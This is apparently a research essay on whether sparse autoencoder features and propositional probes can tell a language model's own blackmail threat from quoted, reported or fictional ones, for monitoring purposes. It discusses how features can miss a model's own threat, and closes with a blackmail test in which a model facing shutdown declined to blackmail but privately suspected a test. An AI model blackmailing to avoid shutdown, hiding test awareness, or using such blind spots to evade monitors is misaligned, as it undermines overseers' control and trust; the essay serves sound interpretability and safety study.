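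Critics reply that a meaning can affect readers even when it contributes nothing to the sentence. Most people who read that "Hitler" is a German surname will think of the man, and many will react to the thought. They add that a quoted slur usually offends less than one aimed at somebody. Quotation explains this difference if the offense comes from the slur's meaning, but it is less clear why a ban on the word should be weaker inside quotation marks.

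Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, stress that even "mere tokenings" of slurs (simply producing the word) are often taboo. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, answers that hearing a slur offends people because they recognise it as that particular word. Either way, a feature meant to detect this kind of offence should be active on a quoted slur, whereas a feature for contempt towards a group shouldn't be active on a slur's dictionary entry.

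A reporter can avoid a slur by paraphrasing, but an accurate paraphrase of a secret still gives it away. A newspaper that prints a stolen password discloses it whether the password appears in a quotation, an indirect report or an angry editorial. In the blackmail case, a newspaper that illustrated its court report with the photos would do what the defendant had threatened to do, however disapproving the caption. A feature that responds to the content in every setting is the right one for detecting harms like these, since a feature for commitment would miss them.

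### Four requirements

For blackmail and other wrongs that do depend on who means the words, pairs of examples can show what a feature would need to encode. If two texts differ in only one respect and only one is a threat by its writer, a feature that ignored that difference would have the same value on both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

A feature would first need to encode what a sentence says, beyond the topics it mentions. "Pay me and I publish the photos" is an ordinary offer from a photographer to a magazine. Replacing "and" with "or" turns it into a threat. A feature that responded only to money and photographs would not distinguish the offer from the threat.

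A feature also has to encode the source, meaning the person or character whose words or claim the text presents. The word "I" doesn't identify the source on its own, because the defendant and the model both use it. Recanati distinguishes the person who produces the words from the person performing the act that the words indicate. They are usually the same person, but someone speaking ironically or reporting another's speech produces words that indicate someone else's act.

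A writer can be the source of some words without being committed to their content. For example, an email might say, "Suppose I wrote, 'Pay me or I publish the photos.' You would go straight to the police." The writer made up the threat but is only supposing it. A writer can be committed to a content, committed against it, or neither, and here the writer is neither.

The last requirement is scope, the stretch of text that a frame governs. These two passages contain the same words in the same order:

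- The defendant wrote, "Pay me." I will publish the photos on Friday.
- The defendant wrote, "Pay me. I will publish the photos on Friday."

In the first passage the writer announces that he will publish the photos, while in the second the defendant announces that he will. The only difference between the passages is the position of the closing quotation mark. A model that reads from left to right has to keep track, at each word, of whether the quotation is still open. It also has to handle nested frames, such as a letter quoted by a character in a novel.

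A model's activity only has to contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model doesn't need a separate feature for each requirement. The answers for the six settings of the running example are below, with 1 for a feature that should be active and 0 for one that should not. The writer is whoever produces the whole text, such as the reporter in the court reports.

| Setting | Content | Source of the threat | Writer's commitment to it | Frame and its scope | Topic feature | Commitment feature |
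|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's email | Threat | The model | For | None | 1 | 1 |
| Direct court report | Threat | The defendant | Neither | Quotation, up to the closing mark | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect court report | Threat | The defendant | Neither | Report, everything after "told her" | 1 | 0 |
| Novel | Threat | The colonel | Neither | Fiction, the whole scene, with quotation inside it | 1 | 0 |
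| Columnist | Threat | Anyone who might write it | Against | Quotation inside a condemnation | 1 | 0 |
| Spelling exercise | A word and its length | Nobody | Neither | Quotation, one word | 0 | 0 |

The topic feature here is for threats. A broader feature for anything related to blackmail might reasonably be active on the spelling exercise too. The last column would stay the same if a model wrote all six texts, because the colonel is still the one making the threat in the novel, no matter who wrote it.

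The table records only commitment to the threat. The court reporter is committed to a different claim, that the defendant wrote these words. A text can therefore contain a threat and a sincere assertion without containing a sincere threat, so a model has to track which content each commitment applies to, a problem researchers call binding.

### What one unit can compute

A single sparse autoencoder feature is enough for the last column of the table, provided that the activity already contains two quantities. Let h be 1 when the text presents wrongful content and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 when the present speaker is committed to that sentence's content and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, the feature is

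f = ReLU(h + c − 1)

| Example | h | c | h + c − 1 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted remark that the meeting is on Tuesday | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A sincere remark that the meeting is on Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A quoted threat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's own threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes "wrongful content AND the present speaker is committed" only if h never exceeds 1. The blackmail feature in the earlier made-up example had a value of 2.5, and a quoted threat at that strength would wrongly activate the unit, giving 2.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5. Changing the unit to ReLU(h + 3c − 3) fixes this for values of h up to 3, but a quoted threat with an h of 4 would still activate it. Such a feature might therefore make mistakes on unusually vivid quotations.

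With a cancel feature, the same unit becomes ReLU(h − k), since c = 1 − k. The earlier made-up activity, (3, 0.4) for the email and (3, 2) for the court report, already allows something like this. Weights of 1 and −2 with no bias give 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 on the email and 3 − 4 = −1 on the report, which ReLU turns into 0. But the resulting feature only detects threats outside courtrooms. If the novel's activity were (3, 0), the feature would have the value 3 there, higher than on the real threat. Excluding fiction would require subtracting another term, and excluding other frames would require more.

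Subtracting a term for each frame fails when one frame undoes another. In "This is not a joke: pay me or I publish the photos," the negation undoes the joking frame and should restore the commitment. But if one cancel feature responds to joking and another to "not", the unit subtracts twice and stays at 0 on a real threat.

A similar difficulty affects features for bad values. Someone might want a single feature for text that endorses the bad or condemns the good. It should be active on "Blackmailers deserve every penny" and "Anyone who reports a blackmailer belongs in prison", but not on the columnist's sentence, which condemns the bad, or on praise for the police, which endorses the good.

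Let s be +1 if the writer endorses something and −1 if the writer condemns it. Let v be +1 if the thing is good and −1 if it is bad. The feature should be active exactly when the signs differ, a pattern that logicians call exclusive or. With weights p and q and a bias b, the requirements are:

1. Endorses the bad: p − q + b > 0
2. Condemns the good: −p + q + b > 0
3. Endorses the good: p + q + b ≤ 0
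4. Condemns the bad: −p − q + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. The same proof applies to a linear probe.

Detecting both kinds of mismatch between s and v takes two units. ReLU(s − v − 1) is active only when the writer endorses something bad, and ReLU(v − s − 1) only when the writer condemns something good. A sparse autoencoder working from s and v alone would therefore need at least two features to cover both cases, and a researcher searching for a single one would not find it.

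The proof assumes that the activity contains the two signs but nothing that combines them. By the middle of a large model, earlier layers may already have computed the product sv, which is −1 in both of the cases the feature should detect and +1 in the other two. If the product has its own direction in the activity, a single unit, ReLU(−sv), is enough. So if a linear probe succeeded on all four kinds of sentence, and no telltale words revealed the answer, that would be evidence that the model had combined stance and content before the probed layer.

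## One feature for a concept, or separate features for its settings

Even if a model distinguishes a threat from a report of one, a dictionary trained on its activity may not have a feature for the difference. On one view, a good feature stands for a concept wherever it occurs, so a single blackmail feature should be active on the email, the court report and the novel. On the other, a large enough dictionary will have separate features for these settings. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet provides evidence for both views.

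### One feature for discussion and examples

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of them. They located it by looking for features that distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones, so it is more than a feature for code. It is also active on images of people bypassing security measures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. A similar feature for backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, is active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

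The researchers see this generality as a reason for optimism. They hope interpretability can serve as a "test set for safety" that helps show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. The dangerous cases may be ones nobody has seen yet. If features respond to both discussion and examples, an autoencoder trained on text that discusses a danger may learn a feature that also responds to the danger itself. The researchers call this observation very preliminary, but the reasoning applies well to blackmail. There is plenty of text about blackmail but presumably very little blackmail written by language models, so an autoencoder could hardly learn a feature from the models' blackmail alone.

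A general feature can also do more than match words. Templeton and colleagues describe one that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on a function called "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when it defines "bar" as multiplication. Another feature is active on bugs in several programming languages but not on typos in English prose.

The obvious drawback of a general feature is false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 texts out of a million are about blackmail, and that one of the 1,000 is a real blackmail email. A feature that is active on exactly those 1,000 gives 999 false alarms. But it doesn't miss the email, and it leaves only 1,000 texts for a person or another model to read.

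The distinction between concrete and abstract also differs somewhat from the one between use and mention. A textbook may print vulnerable code as a warning, in which case the code is a concrete example but is mentioned rather than used. The vulnerability feature responds to both examples and discussion, but this doesn't show whether it responds differently when a model writes the same code into a user's program.

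### Separate features for two kinds of praise

The most promising evidence for the second view is a pair of features that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Sycophantic praise" and "Sarcastic praise". The passages that activate the first most strongly include "You are a generous and gracious man" and a toast to the Emperor Nero. In the passages that most strongly activate the second, one person writes that somebody's massive intellect is wasted on an internet forum, and another asks for "more of your amazing market insight". At first sight, the dictionaries have one feature for praise that a speaker offers as praise and another for praise that a speaker merely echoes, in Sperber and Wilson's sense.

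However, the passages differ in wording as well as in sincerity. The sarcastic ones are all about how clever somebody is, and most look like forum comments. The sycophantic ones read like film dialogue and are full of emperors, lords and masters. A feature could separate the two groups by vocabulary, or by the kind of website they come from, without representing sincerity. For example, "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears" would be an odd compliment in any setting, so a feature could respond to its wording alone.

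Sincerity may not be what separates the labels. Sycophants often don't mean their praise either, but they want the listener to believe it, whereas sarcastic speakers want the listener to notice that they don't mean it. Some of the sycophantic passages could also be sarcastic, such as one that addresses somebody as "your Czarness".

The two features also come from different dictionaries, the sycophantic one from a dictionary with about 1 million features and the sarcastic one from a dictionary with about 34 million. They therefore don't show that any single dictionary separates the two kinds of praise. The smaller dictionary's feature might be active on both.

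A better test would use the same words in two settings. Someone could say "You're a genius" to a friend who has just solved a hard problem, or to one who has just locked the keys in the car. If a feature were active on only one of these remarks, and the pattern held across many such pairs on different topics, vocabulary could not explain the difference.

Two other labels from the 1-million dictionary suggest that dictionaries mix the two designs. One label describes someone who answers "I'm fine" insincerely, and the other covers quotation marks and reported speech, whatever the content. If the labels are right, the first feature combines a particular content with a particular setting, while the second represents a setting that many contents can share.

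### What the sparsity penalty rewards

A small calculation shows which of these designs gives a lower training loss. Let a and q be perpendicular directions of length 1, with a for threats and q for quotation. Suppose the model's activity on a quoted threat is a + q.

A dictionary with one feature for each direction rebuilds this activity exactly by setting both features to 1, which gives a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A dictionary with a combined feature for quoted threats, pointing in the direction (a + q)/√2, can also rebuild it exactly. The length of a + q is √2 by Pythagoras' theorem, so the combined feature's value is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The combined feature therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ for each quoted threat.

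Using one combined feature reduces the penalty more as the number of parts grows. For example, a threat that a character in a novel quotes from a letter might have a content direction, a quotation direction and a fiction direction. The penalty would then be 3λ for three shared features and about 1.73λ for one combined feature. The reduction is smaller if the directions overlap. If the angle between a and q is 60 degrees, the penalty for the combined feature is 1.73λ instead of 1.41λ, while the penalty for the shared pair is still 2λ.

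Some newer autoencoders limit or penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. Representing a quoted threat with one combined feature, instead of one for the threat and one for the quotation, then halves the number that counts towards the limit or penalty.

But each combined feature is useful for only one combination. To cover 1,000 wrongs in 6 frames, a dictionary needs 6,000 combined features, or 1,000 + 6 = 1,006 shared ones. Its size is fixed before training, so the 4,994 extra features would have to take the place of features for something else.

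Suppose λ = 0.1, as in the earlier made-up example. A concept of strength 1 that has no feature adds 1 to the squared error each time it occurs. Giving it a feature removes that error and adds 0.1 to the penalty, so the total loss falls by 0.9. Adding a combined feature for two concepts that already have features lowers the loss by only 0.059. A combination therefore has to occur about 15 times as often as a missing concept before giving it a feature lowers the loss more. This suggests that small dictionaries will mostly have shared features, and that combined features will appear as dictionaries grow, starting with the most common combinations.

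*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same trade-off with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

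Researchers looked for features in GPT-2 that are combinations of other features by training a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, words beginning with a capital E and a few others. To test these breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature they belonged to from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. The same method could still be used on a feature labelled "blackmail" to see whether quotation or fiction is one of its parts.

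A dictionary that learns a combination isn't always mistaken. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used tiny artificial datasets to test whether the penalty makes autoencoders learn common combinations instead of the "true" features. A reader of the post objected in the comments that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones its makers had intended. One of the authors agreed, and conceded that the autoencoder wasn't really learning combinations there. The same problem arises with real text. If nearly every ransom demand that a model has read was in a crime novel, "ransom demand in a crime novel" might describe what it has learned better than two separate concepts would.

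### Rare settings come last

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more than 50% likely to have a feature for one of these once the word's frequency in the text reached slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. (Many features in large dictionaries are never active, and the dictionary with 34 million features had only about 12 million that worked.) By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.

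The researchers measured this for single words, but the result should roughly hold for combinations. Suppose blackmail comes up once per million tokens, and one in a hundred of those passages is a real threat by its writer. A general blackmail feature would then need a dictionary with about a million working features, and a feature for real blackmail would need about 100 million. Blackmail in film dialogue is presumably much more common than real blackmail, so it would get its own feature in a smaller dictionary. If so, enlarging the dictionary may well separate the settings, consistent with the second view, but the setting that matters most to someone monitoring a model would be among the last to get its own feature.

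Several general features can sometimes jointly identify a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary with no feature for New York City could still identify it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

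Splitting a concept into several features need not cause problems. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants to detect both can use both features. Similarly, if a dictionary had one feature for threats in novels and another for threats in the news, a researcher who found both could combine them.

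The same researchers identified a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seems to stand for words beginning with S. It is active on most of these words but not on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" is active, and its direction contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction.

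The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, so the penalty is lower if one feature represents both the word and its first letter, and the general feature for S stays inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. An autoencoder with four features recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only alongside the first, the autoencoder's feature for the first was inactive whenever the second was present. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider or sparser dictionaries.

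Absorption could make a topic feature look as if it distinguished use from mention. The table below compares two dictionaries, again using the directions a and q. One has features for threats and for quotation, and the other also has a combined feature for quoted threats.

| | Writer's own threat (a) | Quoted threat (a + q) | Quoted recipe (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two features** | | | |
| Threat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
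| Quotation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | λ | 2λ | λ |
| **Three features** | | | |
| Threat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quoted threat | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Penalty | λ | 1.41λ | λ |

In the second dictionary, the threat feature is active on the writer's own threat and inactive on the quoted one, as a commitment feature should be. Its encoder subtracts the quotation part from the threat part, like the unit ReLU(h − k) in the previous section. But it is inactive on quoted threats only because another feature covers them. If threats in song lyrics were too rare to have their own feature, the threat feature would be active on them too. So a researcher who thinks they have found a commitment feature should test it on unusual frames as well as common ones.

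The opposite error, assuming that a general feature covers every setting, is more dangerous. If threats in emails were common enough to have their own feature, the general threat feature could be inactive on the model's blackmail email, and someone watching only the general feature would miss the threat. Chanin and colleagues make a similar point about bias and deception: anyone monitoring for these needs to know that a feature catches every case. On the first-letter task, no dictionary's features did as well as a linear probe.

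These gaps are hard to notice from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, because those passages don't include the missing cases. Templeton and colleagues could measure how often a feature's label fitted the text when the feature was active. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active on text that fits its label, partly because such text is difficult to generate without bias.

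### Features that occur together

A model could also represent a concept with several features that are usually active together, which falls between one feature for all settings and a separate feature for each. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B were active on the same token. Many pairs occurred together less often than expected by chance, but some occurred together much more often and formed clusters.

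One cluster of features in Gemma responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central feature is active in every case, and others are active on "one of", "some of" or "all of". Phrases for amounts in between activate a mixture, with the "some of" feature stronger on "many of" and the "all of" feature stronger on "almost all of". Distinguishing these phrases therefore requires knowing how strongly the features are active as well as which ones are.

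A dictionary might represent threats in the same way, with a central feature that is active in every setting and other features for quotation, fiction or the model's own voice. Someone who looked only at the central feature would conclude that the dictionary ignored the setting. Clusters became smaller and less common as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if combined features gradually replaced them. So the same difference could appear as a cluster in a small dictionary and as separate features in a large one.

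### Whether dictionaries find the same features

Researchers could settle the disagreement by looking at a good dictionary if dictionaries listed the concepts a model uses. According to Leask and colleagues, the units in such a list would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from one into another. Some features from the larger dictionaries improved the smaller ones, which were therefore incomplete. Others repeated or combined what the smaller ones already contained. They conclude that no single size gives the right list and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger ones to be easier.

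Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent than those that keep the K largest values. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

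*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better reproducibility across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with different seeds and 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features came back nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features tended to be rarer, and their labels were more often about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions.

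They also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of the model's activity, even though the individual directions differ. For instance, in the threat example, one run might learn the directions a and q, and another might learn a and (a + q)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, so both dictionaries capture the same information, but only the second has a feature for quoted threats.

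This is more reassuring for ordinary concepts than for use and mention. A feature for threats in general is probably closer to the stable kind than to a feature for fragments of words. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that rare or context-specific features vary substantially between runs, and a feature for threats that the writer means would be both rare and context-specific. The review suggests reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and it leaves open whether dictionaries recover "true" features, if there are any.

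The usual measure of stability may also be too coarse for this purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. In the made-up example, the directions for threats and quoted threats are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.707. If one run learned the general feature and another learned only the quoted version, the rule would count them as a match. The two directions are even closer when the threat part of the activity is stronger than the quotation part. A high stability score therefore doesn't show that two dictionaries represent settings the same way. Comparing their features on the same threat inside and outside quotation would be more informative.

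Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recur across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. Using them should make findings easier to reproduce, although selecting for recurring features could also remove features for rare settings.

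## The view that the difference lies in how features are combined

Even if a dictionary had excellent features for threats, quotation and every person in a court report, a list of the active features might not show who threatened whom. Chalmers (2025) gives the general argument in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "conceptual interpretability" to mean identifying the concepts a model is using, and "propositional interpretability" to mean identifying its attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. A proposition is a content in Frege's sense, and believing it is one way of being committed to it.

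Chalmers argues that identifying a system's active concepts is not enough to interpret it, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents "Australians are unsuccessful" might believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal.

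### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers proposes building a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes and the propositions they are about. His sample log, for a chess program, has a goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the decision to make that move. For the blackmail case, a log might contain:

Judgement: The defendant threatened to publish the photos.
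Goal: I summarise the court report.

Or it might contain:

Judgement (0.8): If I threaten to publish the photos, she will pay.
Goal: She pays me.
Action: I send the threat.

Anyone with such a log could tell the court report from the blackmail email. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believes and desires. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and the list would be endless. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, and expects even this to take decades. The log doesn't require a model to have a mind, because "goal" can be used in a thin sense that applies even to a thermostat.

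Sparse autoencoders are useful here because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. They could attach one to a working model and record the active features at every token. But Chalmers thinks this record would mostly list concepts, and he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. A rough count supports ruling that out. With 100 people and 50 kinds of wrong, there are 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 propositions in which one person wrongs another. Adding "so-and-so said that" to the front of each, with any of the 100 people as the speaker, gives 49.5 million, more than the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

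Chalmers also finds it unclear whether autoencoders capture attitudes, though he allows that some features might. For example, a feature could encode a model's uncertainty, and the feature for unsafe code might represent the proposition that the code is unsafe.

A feature that is active when a model flatters might mark a disposition instead of a concept, since people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. A feature that marked a disposition to blackmail could likewise be active during the real threat and inactive on the court report, which would make it useful for monitoring. But the passages that most strongly activate the sycophantic praise feature are flattery written by people, such as the toast to Nero. They are better evidence that the feature represents flattery in text than that it marks the model's own tendency to flatter.

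### Two sentences with the same features

These sentences differ only in who did what:

- Ann condemned Bob's threat.
- Bob condemned Ann's threat.

Both sentences would presumably activate features for Ann, Bob, condemning and threats. If a model represented each sentence by adding the directions for those four features, the two sums would be identical, and nobody could tell from them who made the threats. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

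Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are inherently limited in representing relations like these. But language models can easily identify who made the threat, so their activity must contain more than an unordered sum of features. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for lists of features than for models. Recording the token at which each feature is active helps a little, but word order is a poor guide to roles. "Bob's threat appalled Ann" and "Bob condemned Ann's threat" both begin with Bob, but he made the threat only in the first.

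A model could keep track of roles by giving each one its own slot. Wattenberg and Viégas write this as

r = Ax + By

where x and y are the directions for two things, and A and B are matrices, which turn one direction into another. In a made-up example, Ann is (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), so plain addition gives (1, 1) for both sentences. Now suppose that A copies the person who condemns into the first two of four numbers, and B copies the person who threatens into the last two:

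Ann condemned Bob's threat: (1, 0, 0, 1)
Bob condemned Ann's threat: (0, 1, 1, 0)

An autoencoder trained on such activity would probably learn two features for each person, such as Ann as condemner and Ann as threatener. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo features". They would solve the problem of the two sentences, although an automatic labeller might well call both "Ann". Whether real networks work like this is an open question, but a language model's attention layers, which copy information from one token to another, do something similar.

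### Reports inside reports

Reports can also contain other reports, as in "The paper wrote that the prosecutor said that the defendant had threatened her". Each report adds a source, and grammar doesn't limit the number of sources. If every level had its own slot, a dictionary would need a separate copy of each person's feature for each level. For 1,000 people and three levels, that is only 3,000 features, but the copies for deep levels would be rare, and rare features are the last to appear in a dictionary.

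A model could instead reuse the same two matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme for building trees in which M₁ marks one branch and M₂ the other. Applied to reports, M₁ could mark the source and M₂ whatever the source said. With p for the prosecutor and d for the defendant, the relevant parts of the activity would be:

The prosecutor said that the defendant threatened her: M₁p + M₂M₁d
The defendant said that the prosecutor threatened her: M₁d + M₂M₁p

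Putting the first sentence inside another report would add another M₂ in front of everything in it. In principle the nesting can continue forever, but a model has a fixed number of layers to build the structure and a fixed-length list of numbers to store it. Wattenberg and Viégas think attention could naturally build small trees of fixed depth, and suggest looking for them in real networks.

Someone monitoring for blackmail often doesn't need the whole tree, because one layer of reporting is usually enough to show that the threat isn't the writer's. One exception is "I told you on Monday that I would publish the photos unless you paid", which both reports the threat and renews it, because the writer is the person who made it. A model can recognise this only if it attributes the reported threat to the writer.

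### How models bind names to facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied such connections in a much simpler setting. A typical text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question follows about which city Bob lives in. The model has to keep Bob together with Thailand to answer "Bangkok". Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it does so by adding a marker, which they call a binding ID, to both members of each pair:

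Activity at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b₀
Activity at "France" = g(France) + c₀
Activity at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b₁
Activity at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c₁

Here f and g give the directions for names and countries, and matching numbers mark a pair. In LLaMA 30b, the researchers replaced the activity at "France" with the activity at a different country's name in another text. The model then connected Alice with the new country and still answered correctly about Bob. Changing the signals that encode where each name or country appeared in the text made little difference.

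They then changed only the markers. They estimated the difference b₁ − b₀ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names cancel out. They added this difference to the activity at "Alice" and subtracted it from the activity at "Bob", which should make the model swap the two people's countries. Accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to 1% or less. Swapping the countries' markers had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets, which should cancel out, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

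The markers also worked across tasks to some extent. In texts with three pairs, markers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own markers and 33% for guessing. Markers from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The swaps worked better in larger models, but the models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

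If a model used such markers for people and acts, the sentences about the threat might produce these features:

| Word | Ann condemned Bob's threat | Bob condemned Ann's threat |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Ann, marker 0 | Bob, marker 0 |
| "condemned" | Condemning, marker 0 | Condemning, marker 0 |
| Second name | Bob, marker 1 | Ann, marker 1 |
| "threat" | Threat, marker 1 | Threat, marker 1 |

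Even with the markers in the dictionary, both sentences have the same list of active features. To find out who made the threat, a reader has to check which name shares a token with marker 1. The markers would also be hard to label, since "marker 1" stands for a different person in every text.

### Probes for whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to read whole propositions from a model called Tulu-2-13b. Each text describes two people, giving a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each, so there are six propositions to find. The method has three steps:

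1. Four probes search the activity at each token for names, countries, occupations and foods.
2. A similarity measure compares the tokens' markers. It uses a 50-dimensional part of the activity, out of 5,120 dimensions, which the researchers located by erasing the binding information and calculating which changes would restore it.
3. The method matches each country, occupation or food with the most similar name and outputs the pair as a proposition, such as "Carol lives in Italy".

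The researchers trained the probes on texts made from simple templates, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they also asked the model about each text. They repeated both tests with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the front. The table gives the share of texts for which each method got exactly the right set of propositions.

| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, with the instruction | Asking, with the instruction |
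|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, the probes scored 0.90 out of 1 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones. The instruction made the model's answers almost useless but hardly affected the probes, so a model's activity can represent a text accurately even when its answers don't match the text. The probes track the text's content and would not show whether the model was lying about it.

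The probes are also far from able to interpret a court report. They choose from short lists of known values, and with three people the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. They also infer the relation from the kind of word, so they label any country linked to a name as the place where that person lives. If Carol denies living in Italy, the probes could therefore output "Carol lives in Italy".

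Another gap is how to represent roles, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work. In "Ann condemned Bob's threat", both people are connected to the threat, so a measure of who goes with what might not show who made the threat. Chalmers finds the method promising but highly regimented, and adds that probing suits states like belief better than goals.

Later research suggests that binding is more complicated. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that looking up a pair by its position works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models combine this lookup with two other mechanisms, one that uses the paired word itself and one that uses a pointer to the answer. A monitor that read only one kind of marker could therefore misidentify who said what in a long document.

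### What a single token may carry

A defender of ordinary features can reply that the model has already combined much of the information. Attention copies information between tokens, so by a middle layer the activity at "threat" may include the fact that Bob made it. One feature at that token could then stand for a threat made by someone other than the model, like the echo features described above. A monitor covering 50 kinds of wrong would need only 100 features, not the 495,000 propositions, to separate the model's own acts from everyone else's.

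The strength of this reply depends on how much information a model stores at one token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects in seven boxes whose contents change. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the activity at the final token. Much of the information seems to remain spread over the text, so the activity at the last word of a court report may not reveal every relation in the report. This is less of a problem for identifying whose threat the current sentence expresses, because predicting the next words requires that information. Testing this would require pairs of sentences with the roles reversed, and a probe limited to the activity at the last word.

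### Describing activity in sentences

Natural language autoencoders also work from one token at a time, but they produce sentences, which can express who did what and with what attitude. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activity h into a written explanation z. The other, the reconstructor, predicts h from z alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the explanations readable. After full training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

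For example, in a blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. The explanations, however, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A feature labelled "manipulation" could also have been active if Claude had been planning to manipulate Kyle, whereas the quoted explanation makes clear who is manipulating whom and that Claude suspects it.

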